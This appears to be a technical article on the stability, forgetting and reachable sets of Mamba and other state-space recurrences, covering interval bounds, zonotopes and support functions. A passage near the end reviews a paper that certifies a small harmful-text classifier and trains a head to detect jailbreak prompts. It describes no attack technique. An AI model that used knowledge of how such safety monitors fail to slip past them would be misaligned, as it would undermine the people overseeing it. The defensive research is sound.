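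Suppose that the starting state and all targets lie in an interval $[m, M]$.

1. If $h_{t-1}$ lies in $[m, M]$, then $h_t$ is a weighted average of two numbers in $[m, M]$.
2. The weights $\lambda_t$ and $1-\lambda_t$ are positive and sum to 1, so $h_t$ lies between those two numbers and therefore in $[m, M]$.
3. By induction, every later state lies in $[m, M]$.

Horbatko (2026) proves this as a lemma in *Sessa* for intervals centred on zero. The absolute value of the state never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $\beta/\kappa$, where $\beta$ bounds $|b_t|$. Humphries and Midgley have also checked the argument in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The robot's memory therefore stays between 0 and 1 however often the robot presses the switch, whereas the fading memory with the fixed factor 0.9 would climb towards 10.

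The more general bound for recurrences is much weaker here. If all decay factors stay below some $\rho < 1$ and no write exceeds $\beta$, the state eventually stays below about $\beta/(1-\rho)$. Mamba's decay factors can come arbitrarily close to 1, so this bound can become arbitrarily large. Rochau notes that with factors equal to 1, a constant write can make the state grow linearly. Mamba avoids this because the weight on the target goes to zero as $\Delta_t$ does, so its writes shrink together with its forgetting.

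Because the targets are activations, the proof needs a bound on them that holds for every input the block can receive. Normalization at the start of the block provides one. Before any learned rescaling, no entry of a layer-normalized vector with 64 entries can exceed $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$ in absolute value. Interval arithmetic then carries such limits through the linear maps, the convolution and the activation function to $b_t$.

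Without normalization, bounded inputs still give a bounded state over a finite sequence, but the bound can rise steeply with the size of the input. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) derives a growth exponent for each part of the block. The timescale, the write weight and the channel's input each grow at most linearly with the input, and the released version of Mamba multiplies them together, so the state can grow like the cube of the input. The readout weights and the gate after the recurrence each add one more power, bringing the exponent to five. A normalization layer in front reduces it to zero. The derivation assumes that $e^{\Delta A}$ never lengthens a state when $A$ is stable. Some stable non-diagonal matrices violate this by making the state grow temporarily, but the assumption holds for Mamba's diagonal $A$.

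### The released code uses a different input term

According to Rochau, the published implementations of Mamba and Mamba-2 compute the decay factor exactly but replace $\frac{1-\lambda_t}{\kappa}b_t$ with its leading term, $\Delta_t b_t$. For $\kappa = 1$ the two versions compare as follows.

| Timescale | Decay factor | Weight on target, exact | Weight on target, released code |
|---|---|---|---|
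| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |

The released update is still a weighted average, but its target is $\Psi(\kappa\Delta_t)\,c_t$, where $\Psi(x) = x/(1-e^{-x})$ lies between 1 and $1+x$. This factor grows without limit as the timescale grows. Let $M$ now bound $|c_t|$. The state then stays within $\Psi(\kappa\Delta_{\max})M$ only if the timescale has an upper bound $\Delta_{\max}$. Humphries and Midgley point out that the timescale still needs no lower bound.

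Mamba starts training with timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, where the enlargement is at most 5% for $\kappa = 1$. The enlargement matters more for coordinates that decay quickly. Humphries and Midgley found decay rates of up to 17 after training. At a timescale of 0.1, a rate of 17 roughly doubles the target. In the robot's memory, one press would set the state to 5 instead of 0.993, and the state would take 231 steps to fall below 0.5 instead of 69. A proof of the door property based on the exact equation would therefore be wrong about a model that runs the released code.

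### Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and a core with physical time

The 16 state coordinates of a Mamba channel have different decay rates, but at each step the input scales all of these rates by the same factor. If one coordinate has rate 1 and another has rate 16, then when the slower one has kept half of an old value, the faster one has kept $0.5^{16}$, about 0.002%. This relation holds for every input sequence, so it can be read from the parameters even though neither memory length can. In Mamba-2, all state coordinates in a head (a group of channels processed together) share one decay factor, so the matrix at each step is a single number times the identity.

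Mamba-3 makes the decay factor complex, and the weighted average no longer applies, because $1-\lambda_t$ is then a complex number and cannot serve as a weight. Its write also combines the current signal with the previous one:

$$h_t = \lambda_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\big[(1-g_t)\,\lambda_t\, b_{t-1} + g_t\, b_t\big],$$

where the network computes $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the input. Humphries and Midgley exclude Mamba-3 from their results for the first of these reasons. However, the triangle inequality still gives a bound on the state's absolute value. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest decay rate and $\beta$ a bound on $|b_t|$. The write is at most $\Delta_t\beta$, which leads back to the released code's case, and a state that starts in the disc of radius

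$$\frac{\beta\,\Delta_{\max}}{1-e^{-\kappa\Delta_{\max}}}$$

stays there. The disc says nothing about the angle. In a room where the door opens every 16 steps, a proof would need to know when the memory's oscillation peaks, and a Mamba-3 coordinate has no fixed period, since the angle it turns in one step depends on the input.

Mamba's timescale is a learned gate with no physical unit. *TIDES* instead proposes a core that sets the step size to the real time between observations and computes the decay rate from the input. The oscillation frequency stays a fixed parameter, so we can read the period in seconds. To keep the core stable for every input, the decay rate is computed with a function that is always negative, such as $-\exp(\theta)$.

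The paper compares these designs on a simulated row of 40 detectors that glow after a flash and fade at one of three rates, depending on their zone. A Mamba-like core received the elapsed time as an extra input and fitted the clock speeds in the training data, but its effective decay drifted at other speeds. S5 handled new speeds well but could not represent three fade rates at once. TIDES did both. The test is small and was designed to expose these weaknesses, but it shows that a Mamba timescale of 0.01 should not be read as a duration.

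### Why eigenvalues at each step can mislead

Since every decay factor in Mamba is below 1, it may seem enough to check the eigenvalues of each step's matrix. For general matrices this check is unsafe. Consider a core whose input selects one of two matrices:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad ST = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

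$S$ and $T$ each have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so applying either one repeatedly eventually shrinks every state toward zero. But the product $ST$ has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, because $S$ adds twice the second coordinate to the first and $T$ adds twice the first to the second, so alternating them makes each coordinate feed the other. An input sequence that alternates between them can enlarge the state about 1,800-fold in ten steps.

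The relevant growth rate is the joint spectral radius, the largest growth rate over all orders in which the inputs can combine the matrices. For $S$ and $T$ it is at least $\sqrt{4.49} \approx 2.12$ per step.

Diagonal matrices don't have this problem because their product is also diagonal. Over $t$ steps, coordinate $i$ is multiplied by $\lambda_{1,i}\lambda_{2,i}\cdots\lambda_{t,i}$, with the factors in any order, and no other coordinate contributes. The worst growth rate is therefore the largest decay factor that any coordinate can have at any step, which never exceeds 1 in Mamba.

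According to Rochau, one fixed change of coordinates makes all of a core's matrices diagonal if and only if every pair commutes ($AA' = A'A$) and each matrix is diagonalizable. When both conditions hold, the norm of any product is at most the largest product of decay factors in one coordinate, times the condition number of the change of coordinates. $S$ and $T$ fail both conditions. Mamba's matrices would commute within a channel even if $A$ were not diagonal, because $e^{\Delta A}e^{\Delta' A} = e^{(\Delta+\Delta')A}$, but a non-diagonal $A$ could still cause temporary growth.

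The change of coordinates has to be the same at every step. Rochau shows that coordinates that depend on the input history can turn any sequence of invertible matrices, including one that alternates between $S$ and $T$, into identity matrices. The growth then reappears in the maps that write to the state and read from it.

Matrices that do not commute can also keep a state from growing. DeltaNet, another recurrent architecture, uses matrices of the form $I - \beta kk^\top$, where $k$ has length 1 and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 2. These matrices generally do not commute, but each is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so neither a single matrix nor a product of them ever lengthens a state.

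### When the timescale goes to zero

In a stable fixed core, two copies with different starting states converge at a rate that the spectrum gives. In a Mamba coordinate, two copies with the same inputs never drift further apart, but they need not converge. Their difference after $t$ steps is the initial difference times

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_t = \exp\!\Big(-\kappa\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Delta_s\Big).$$

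Only the accumulated timescale matters, and the inputs control it. Horbatko describes a timescale near zero as freezing time, because the coordinate then keeps its state and adds almost none of its input. Unlike a fixed coordinate with an eigenvalue of 1, a frozen one does not accumulate its inputs. Freezing lets a model keep a record of a switch press for as long as the task requires.

When the input controls the decay, no forgetting rate holds for all inputs. Horbatko proves that old inputs fade exponentially if the accumulated timescale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Without that condition, they may fade slowly or not at all. If $\Delta_t = 1/t$, the total grows like $\ln t$ and a difference between two copies shrinks only like $t^{-\kappa}$. If $\Delta_t = 2^{-t}$, the total never exceeds 1, and for $\kappa = 1$ more than a third of the difference remains forever.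 Input-to-state stability requires that the state stay bounded and that the starting state's effect disappear at a guaranteed rate. Mamba's core meets the first requirement whenever its targets are bounded, but it meets the second only if the timescale, or at least its average over long stretches, has a positive lower bound.

Softplus has no such bound over all real numbers. Normalization limits $z_t$, which gives some positive floor, but the floor can be too small to help. In one trained model, Humphries and Midgley could guarantee only that the timescale stays above about $10^{-21}$, which for $\kappa = 1$ allows a memory length of about $10^{21}$ steps. This is a lower bound from interval arithmetic, and the timescales that occur in practice are probably far larger. In a second model, they forced the timescale to stay between 0.001 and 0.1, which limits the memory length of even the slowest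 coordinate to about 1,100 steps. They trained each version only once and drew no conclusion about how the restriction affects accuracy.

After a press, the state of the robot's memory is at most 1, and without further presses it falls below 0.5 once the accumulated timescale exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. At 0.01 per step, a 70-step walk from the switch to the zone is long enough. But if the timescale is only 0.0001 whenever the robot is near a window, a 70-step walk past the window would leave the memory at about 0.993, and the model would still predict an open door. A proof of the door property therefore has to show that the accumulated timescale exceeds $\ln 2$ on every route from the switch to the zone. If the timescale depends only on the current position and action, this is a shortest-path problem on a map of the room, where the length of each step is its timescale.

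Forgetting is easier to guarantee for typical inputs than for the worst case. In *State-space systems as dynamic generative models*, Ortega and Rossmannek (2024) study state-space systems in general rather than Mamba, and prove that for random inputs the output distribution can be unique under contraction conditions strictly weaker than those required for arbitrary inputs. For a Mamba coordinate, a simple version follows from the law of large numbers. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the timescale accumulated over $t$ steps grows like $t$ times the average timescale, so the coordinate forgets exponentially with probability 1, whether or not the timescale has a floor. This argument does not help to prove the door property, because a planner chooses the robot's actions and could keep choosing ones that freeze the memory.

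### What the published stability results cover

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, wanted to know whether small errors, such as those from rounding to 16-bit numbers, can build up in Mamba's recurrence. They bounded the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average growth rate of a small deviation:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T \ln\left\lVert \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right\rVert.$$

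In Mamba, each of these Jacobians is a diagonal matrix of decay factors, so the norm of the product is at most 1 and the exponent is at most 0. The paper concludes that deviations in the state and the output do not grow exponentially in either Mamba or Mamba-2.

The proof treats the timescale and the matrices that write and read the state as fixed, but changing the input changes them too. If a new input raises the timescale at one step from 0.01 to 5, the core overwrites a memory that it would otherwise have kept, and an analysis with fixed gates cannot detect this. With fixed gates, the weighted average already proves the stronger result that the difference between two runs never exceeds the larger of their initial difference and the largest difference between their targets. Halloran and colleagues also write that nearby trajectories converge whenever the exponent is at most 0, but a frozen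 memory has an exponent of 0 and preserves every difference.

The experiments compared the accuracy of full-precision and 16-bit models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In one 16-bit format, the average change was 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia, a family of transformers of similar sizes. In the other, it was 0.48 for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia. The results are consistent with a stable recurrence but are only weak evidence for it, because transformers have no recurrence and their accuracy changed by about as much.

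Horbatko lets the gates respond to the input and bounds how strongly an output depends on one earlier input by a constant times the decay accumulated since then. Changing an input alters the gate and the write at that step, and the difference then decays with the state. The bound assumes that each gate depends only on the current input, but Mamba's convolution extends an input's direct effect over a few more steps. It also requires bounded activations and derivatives.

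Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, work in continuous time and split Mamba's input into a selection signal $x$, which chooses the matrices, and a driving input $u$, which enters the state. This lets them prove statements about every selection signal, including signals that jump from one token to the next. Their main tool is a storage function, which measures the energy in the state and usually has the form $\tfrac12 h^*Qh$. In a passive system, stored energy never rises by more than the input supplies.

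For input-to-state stability, they require a single energy function that decreases under every selection. In its simplest form, the condition asks for a positive definite matrix $P$ and a rate $\mu > 0$ such that

$$A(x)^*P + PA(x) \preceq -2\mu P \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $\preceq$ means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. Without input, the energy $h^*Ph$ then shrinks at a rate of at least $2\mu$ in whatever order the selections come. No such energy function exists for $S$ and $T$, because if both matrices reduced the energy, their product would too. A diagonal Mamba core always satisfies the inequality with $\mu = 0$ and $P = I$. If time is counted in steps, its decay rate is $\kappa\Delta_t$, and a positive $\mu$ again requires a floor on the timescale.

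Zubić and Scaramuzza also show that forgetting can be irreversible. If one storage function works for all selections and assigns no energy to some direction of the state, then no later selection can make that direction affect the output. They consider a single storage function a strong assumption and do not claim that every trained Mamba satisfies it.

They then derived a discrete version of their condition for Mamba's recurrence, checked it at sampled points and added the violations to the training loss of a forecasting model. Across 28 combinations of dataset and forecast horizon, this cut the average violation by about 92% and raised the forecasting error by less than 0.018%. It did not make the forecasts more accurate on corrupted inputs. They say that the sampled condition does not certify the full network, which also contains normalization, residual connections and a component that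 routes inputs between Mamba and another module. Their stability theorem bounds the state of each run, but not how far apart two runs can drift when their inputs select different matrices.

Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, treat Mamba's recurrence as a fixed continuous-time system sampled at input-dependent intervals. They prove that bounded inputs give bounded outputs, and they bound the effect of a change in the input while allowing the gates to change too. For recurrences whose matrices do not share a diagonal form, they give conditions based on a common quadratic energy function, and they provide algorithms that compute the constants from trained weights.

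Their bound on the effect of an input change grows linearly with the length of the sequence. To see why, mark the second run with a tilde and let $e_t = h_t - \tilde h_t$. Subtracting the two weighted averages gives

$$e_t = \lambda_t e_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)(c_t - \tilde c_t) + (\lambda_t - \tilde\lambda_t)(\tilde h_{t-1} - \tilde c_t).$$

The last term comes from the gates. If the timescales of the two runs differ by at most $\eta$, the decay factors differ by at most $\kappa\eta$, and if states and targets lie between $-M$ and $M$, the term is at most $2M\kappa\eta$ per step. For $M = 1$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the bound rises by 0.002 per step. It passes the robot's threshold of 0.5 after 250 steps. After 1,000 steps it reaches 2, the largest difference possible between two states in $[-1, 1]$, so it gives no information from then on.

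A floor on the timescale stops the growth, because old differences then fade at a guaranteed rate. With a floor of 0.01, the contribution of the gates levels off at about 0.2. This level is roughly inversely proportional to the floor, so a floor of $10^{-21}$ does not help at any realistic length. The result holds for one layer without normalization and for inputs from a known bounded set. Humphries and Midgley have since removed the linear growth for a single coordinate by measuring the change in the timescale as a ratio instead of a difference.

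## Which states can the recurrence reach, and can they be computed exactly?

For a fixed core, a verifier can replace such estimates with exact answers. The reachable set after $t$ steps contains every state the core can then be in, given a set of starting states and a bound on each input. The robot's door property requires that no reachable state lead to the prediction "open" while the robot is in the zone. Below, the state starts at zero, and each input $x_t$ can take any value between −1 and 1, independently of the others.

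### The largest value of a coordinate or an output

Take a single real coordinate with the update $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + b\,x_t$. Unrolling it gives a sum of terms $\lambda^j b\,x_{t-j}$, and each term is largest when $x_{t-j}$ is 1 or −1, with the same sign as $\lambda^j b$. Since the inputs are free, all terms can be largest at once, so

$$\max |h_t| = |b|\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}|\lambda|^j = |b|\,\frac{1-|\lambda|^t}{1-|\lambda|}.$$

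As $t$ grows, this approaches $|b|/(1-|\lambda|)$ without reaching it. Scaling down the worst input sequence produces every smaller value, so the reachable set is exactly an interval. With $b = 1$, the limit is 10 for both $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\lambda = -0.9$, but for $\lambda = -0.9$ only an input that alternates between 1 and −1 approaches it. If a tester holds the input at 1 instead, this coordinate settles at about 0.53.

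The same argument works for any output of a core with any number of coordinates. The output is $y_t = \sum_j k_j x_{t-j}$, where $k_j = CA^jB$ is the kernel, and therefore

$$\max |y_t| = \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} |k_j|.$$

If the core has several inputs, $k_j$ is a row of numbers, and the sum includes the absolute value of every entry. For inputs between 0 and 1, such as presses of the robot's switch, the output ranges from the sum of the negative kernel values to the sum of the positive ones. These endpoints are the same if the robot can only press or not press, because they occur when every input is 0 or 1.

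The sum is finite for every stable core, because the powers of $A$ eventually shrink geometrically even if they grow at first. For the triangular matrix from earlier, whose response to a single unit disturbance was $100\,(0.9^j - 0.8^j)$, the sum is $100\,(10 - 5) = 500$. This is the largest value the first coordinate can approach when an input of size at most 1 enters the second coordinate at every step.

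A proof must also bound the terms of the infinite sum that it doesn't compute. For a diagonal core, the terms after the first $N$ add at most $\sum_i |C_iB_i|\,|\lambda_i|^N/(1-|\lambda_i|)$. For example, a diagonal core with the same kernel, input weights of 1, and output weights of 100 and −100 has a remainder of less than 0.03 after 100 terms, so adding 0.03 to the partial sum gives a bound that holds at every horizon.

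For a complex coordinate, the bound on the absolute value can overstate how large the real part gets. The rotating memory with $\lambda = 0.99\,e^{i\pi/8}$, which can follow the timer on the robot's door, has an absolute value of at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. But its real part has the kernel $0.99^j\cos(j\pi/8)$, whose absolute values add up to only about 63. A square wave input that switches sign whenever the cosine does brings the real part close to 63, while a smooth wave of the same period brings it to only about 50.

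### Why the coordinates do not fill a box

The range of each coordinate does not determine which combinations of values can occur. In the diagonal core with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and input weights of 1, the coordinates range up to 10 and 5 in absolute value, but the same inputs drive both. The first coordinate gets near 10 only if the recent inputs are all close to 1, which also brings the second near 5. The state therefore cannot reach the corner $(10, -5)$ of the box defined by these ranges, and in the limit the reachable set fills only about 36% of that box.

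This matters when an output depends on both coordinates. With output weights of 100 and −100, the corner at $(10, -5)$ would give an output of 1,500, but the true maximum is 500. So even the tightest possible box, with every side touching the reachable set, can overstate the range of an output threefold.

The joint set has a simple exact description. After $t$ steps it is

$$\Omega_t = \Big\{\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\alpha_j\,A^jB \;:\; -1\le \alpha_j\le 1\Big\}.$$

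A set of this form is a zonotope. A zonotope has a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point you can reach by starting at the centre and adding each generator multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) uses this representation partly because a linear map can be applied to a zonotope by applying it to the centre and generators. One step of the recurrence therefore multiplies every generator by $A$ and appends the columns of $B$, with no approximation. For a core with 16 coordinates and one input, the exact set after 1,000 steps takes 16,000 numbers to store.

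Other exact representations grow much faster. In their conference slides for *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006) considered storing the set by its corners. In $d$ dimensions, the set may have more than $(2n)^{d-1}/\sqrt d$ corners after about $n$ steps, which is more than $10^{33}$ for 16 dimensions and 100 steps. The usual remedy encloses the set in a simpler shape after every step. This keeps the computation per step constant, but they warn that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zonotopes allow a safer way to save memory. Because old generators shrink, one can enclose the oldest in a single small box at the end of the computation, where later steps cannot enlarge the error.

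### Asking about one direction at a time

A proof about one output can use the support function of the reachable set instead of the whole set. The support function of a set $\Omega$ in direction $\ell$ is the largest value of $\ell\cdot h$ over all points $h$ in $\Omega$. Choosing $\ell = C^\top$ gives the largest output. For a zonotope centred at zero, the support function is the sum of $|\ell\cdot g|$ over the generators $g$.

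At a control conference in 2008, Girard and Le Guernic, in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions*, presented an algorithm that uses two rules. The maximum over a sum of two sets is the sum of their maxima, and the maximum of $\ell\cdot h$ over $A\Omega$ equals the maximum of $(A^\top\ell)\cdot h$ over $\Omega$. Applying these rules repeatedly moves the question back through time. If $I$ is the set of starting states, $V$ is the set of values that the input can add to the state in one step, and $\rho$ denotes a support function, then

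$$\rho_{\Omega_t}(\ell) = \rho_I\big((A^\top)^t\ell\big) + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\rho_V\big((A^\top)^j\ell\big).$$

With $\ell = C^\top$ and a single bounded input, this becomes the kernel sum again. The algorithm stores one vector and multiplies it by $A^\top$ at each step, so it never builds a set that could accumulate error. For random systems with 500 state variables, it computed the exact range of one output over 100 steps in 0.28 seconds on a Pentium IV, while the fastest earlier algorithm the two researchers knew of took 86 seconds. "Exact" here ignores rounding, so a formal certificate would also require rounding every operation outward. A diagonal core needs even less computation, with one multiplication per coordinate at each step.

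The method also gives a worst-case input sequence, because the inputs that attain each maximum together drive the output to its limit. Girard and Le Guernic use such sequences to solve control problems, and a verifier can use them as counterexamples. If the range of the robot's memory crosses a threshold, the signs of the kernel determine which presses make the memory cross it.

Repeating the computation for many directions gives a polyhedron that touches the true set in each direction. This is practical for a few hundred directions but slow for many thousands. In *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, Althoff and Frehse call zonotopes and support functions the most scalable representations and propose combining them because this yields more precise polyhedra than support functions alone.

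The algorithm reuses the vectors $(A^\top)^j\ell$ for every horizon, so it requires the same matrix at every step. In a gated core, the inputs also determine the matrices, so we have to use looser descriptions, such as the interval that contains Mamba's targets.

The exact sums settle any claim that holds with some margin, but borderline claims can be much harder. *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* (Karimov, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) explains that deciding whether a single trajectory of a linear system ever enters a given half-space is a long-standing open problem, even without inputs.

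### How step-by-step boxes lose the answer

Many neural-network verifiers use interval bound propagation, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number and updates them layer by layer. Applied to a recurrence, it stores a box around the state and computes a new box at each step. If $w_t$ is the vector of half-widths of the box, the update is

$$w_t = |A|\,w_{t-1} + |B|\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $|A|$ replaces every entry of $A$ by its absolute value and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Each update is the best possible for a box. The trouble comes from starting the next step from the whole box, including corners that the core cannot reach.

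Interval bounds can grow at every step even when the recurrence is stable. Suppose $A$ rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9, so that its eigenvalues are $0.9\,e^{\pm i\pi/4}$. An upright box around a square tilted by 45 degrees is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square, so the interval bounds grow by a factor of $0.9\sqrt2\approx1.27$ per step. This is called the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the classical version without shrinking, in which a box of width 0.1 goes through eight such rotations. Drawing a new upright box around the result after each rotation makes the final box 16 times as wide as the first, although the eight rotations return the original square to where it began.

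Now let an input of size at most 1 enter the first coordinate of the shrinking rotation. Three methods give these bounds on that coordinate:

| Steps | Step-by-step intervals | Disc in complex coordinates | Exact kernel sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 50 | about 317,000 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| Limit | none | 10 | 6.3 |

The disc comes from treating the two coordinates as one complex number $z$, with the update $z_t = 0.9\,e^{i\pi/4}z_{t-1} + x_t$. Rotation leaves a disc unchanged, so its radius follows $r_t = 0.9\,r_{t-1} + 1$ and never exceeds 10. Diagonal cores such as S4D and the LRU already store their states as complex numbers, but a verifier must bound the absolute value of $z$ to keep the disc. If it bounds the real and imaginary parts separately, it is rotating a box again, and the bounds grow by 27% per step as before.

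Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, states the general condition. The widths converge when the spectral radius of $|A|$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1, and they diverge when it is above 1. For a core that is stable but fails this test, the intervals diverge while the true states stay bounded. Revol's example is a small signal filter,

$$x_n = 1.8\,x_{n-1} - 0.9\,x_{n-2} + 0.047\,(u_n+u_{n-1}+u_{n-2}),$$

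with inputs $u_n$ between 9.95 and 10.05. The spectral radius of its matrix is about 0.95, and simulated values settle around 14. The spectral radius of $|A|$ is about 2.2, and the computed interval is 117 wide after 10 steps and about $10^{33}$ wide after 100. Summing the absolute values of the filter's kernel shows that, once the effect of the starting values has faded, the output stays within 0.3 of 14.1.

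One remedy that Revol compares is computing a box only at every $k$-th step, using $A^k$ and the exact sum of the inputs in between. Since the powers of a stable matrix go to zero, some $k$ always makes the spectral radius of $|A^k|$ smaller than 1. For the 45-degree rotation, $k=2$ is enough, because two steps turn the box by 90 degrees and its sides are again parallel to the axes. The filter needs $k=10$.

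The other remedies change coordinates. If the eigenvectors are perpendicular, suitable coordinates remove the overestimation entirely. Otherwise the bounds involve the condition number of the eigenvector matrix, and in the simplest schemes this factor compounds with every step. Lohner's method recomputes the coordinates at each step so that the factor does not compound in this way, but the number of operations per step then grows with the cube of the state size instead of the square. For S4's HiPPO matrix, the condition number is so large that even one such factor would make the bound useless. The kernel sum avoids the problem because it does not use eigenvectors.

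### A classifier certified with interval bounds

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) applied interval bounds to the trained linear core of a "safety head", a small classifier that reads the input to a language model and flags harmful text. Thapliyal wanted to certify that the classification stays the same when an adversary shifts every coordinate of every word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) by at most $\delta$.

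The certified model is deliberately small, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, 32-dimensional embeddings, and a fixed core that has 8 state coordinates and an unconstrained $8\times8$ matrix. It reads up to 64 words, outputs a logit, and classifies a comment as toxic if the logit is positive. Thapliyal trained it on 10,000 online comments and tried to certify 600 others. An example counts as certified if the whole interval around its logit lies on the correct side of zero.

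The theory rests on the row-sum norm $\|A\|_\infty$, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. If it is below 1, the half-widths of the state box never exceed

$$\frac{\delta\,\|B\|_\infty}{1-\|A\|_\infty},$$

however long the sequence is. To encourage this, Thapliyal added a hinge penalty $\lambda\max(\|A\|_\infty - 1,\,0)$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty shrinks the largest row while its sum exceeds 1 and has no effect below that. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the norm ended at 0.999, and without the penalty it was 1.091. Accuracy barely changed, while the share of correctly classified comments that could be certified rose at every radius:

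| Radius $\delta$ | With penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

These radii are small. At a radius of 0.0001, where the share rises from 41% to 59%, the certificate covers only shifts smaller than the typical distance between a word and its misspelling. Thapliyal attributes this to narrow margins, since correctly flagged toxic comments have an average logit of only 0.14.

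The penalty helps, but the theory behind it claims too much. Thapliyal presents the norm condition as necessary as well as sufficient, and states that the box grows at least as fast as $\|A\|_\infty^t$ when the norm is 1 or more. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its row-sum norm is 2, so by this claim the box should widen at least 1,024-fold in ten steps. But $A^2$ is 0.2 times the identity, and the spectral radius of $|A|$, which here equals $A$, is about 0.45. If each coordinate receives a disturbance of at most $\delta$ per step, the half-widths converge to $3.75\,\delta$ and $1.375\,\delta$. The proof shows only that an upper bound on the box's width diverges, and the width can stay bounded even so. Revol's test is the correct one, and the norm condition is a convenient sufficient condition for passing it. For a diagonal core, both are equivalent to stability,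 because $\|A\|_\infty$ is then the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, so an LRU core meets the norm condition without any penalty.

Thapliyal's own measurements raise the same doubt. In one experiment, the certified share of the unpenalized model drops to zero by 32 words. In another, it is still 42.1% at 64 words and then levels off, which could not happen if the intervals kept growing exponentially. With a norm of 1.091, the spectral radius of $|A|$ could still be below 1, in which case we should expect the share to level off. The paper also gives its main result as 68% in one place and 59% elsewhere.

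Thapliyal also calls the interval bounds exact, meaning the tightest possible interval for the logit. That holds for a single step but not for a sequence. The diagonal core with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 satisfies the norm condition, and its state box is exact, yet reading an output from that box can overstate the range threefold. The exact half-width for this classifier is

$$\delta\Big(\|CB+D\|_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\|CA^jB\|_1\Big),$$

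where $T$ is the number of words, $D$ is a matrix that passes the last word directly to the output, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. With 8 state coordinates and 64 words this takes a negligible amount of computation. It can never certify fewer comments than the interval method, and it would give the true certified share, so part of the gap between the two models may come from the bounding method and not from the models. It would also show whether narrow margins are really the bottleneck.

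In a separate experiment, Thapliyal trained a two-layer S4 head to detect prompts that try to get around a language model's safety rules. The head read word embeddings from a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Thapliyal compared it with a linear probe, a logistic regression on the average of the same embeddings, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on all three benchmarks, while the S4 head scored 0.993, 0.981 and 0.947. Thapliyal concludes that the recurrence adds nothing to detection and that its advantage is formal certification, which no probe can offer. However, the proofs cover only the small toxicity classifier, not the S4 head.

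A linear probe is also easy to certify. If its weights are $w$ and every embedding coordinate shifts by at most $\delta$, then each coordinate of the average also shifts by at most $\delta$, and the score changes by at most $\delta\|w\|_1$. This bound is exact because the worst shift attains it, and it does not depend on the length of the text. However, the probe cannot use the order of its inputs because it averages them. Its score is the same whether a robot presses the switch before or after walking to the zone, so a model of the door needs a recurrence or some other way to keep track of time.

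## How much precision is lost in the nonlinear parts around the recurrence?

The ranges above are exact for a fixed core, but to predict an open door, the robot's model also applies several operations before and after the recurrence. Most of them are nonlinear, and a proof has to carry its bounds through all of them. Humphries and Midgley measured the resulting loss of precision in small Mamba models. For one coordinate of the core, their bound on the effect of a small input change is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible. For the block around the core, their bound is at least 300,000 times larger than any effect they could produce.

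### What surrounds the core

Before the recurrence, a Mamba block applies layer normalization, an input projection, a short convolution and an activation function. The normalization subtracts the mean of the input vector from each entry, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. The activation function, SiLU, multiplies each value x by the logistic function of x, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes very negative ones towards zero. The input projection also produces a second set of channels, which bypasses the convolution and the recurrence and feeds a gate.

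After the core has updated its state, three operations follow:

1. The readout multiplies the state by weights that the block computes from the input, and adds a multiple of the channel's input.
2. A multiplicative gate multiplies each channel's readout by the SiLU of the matching gate channel.
3. An output projection maps the channels back to the original width, and a residual connection adds the block's own input.

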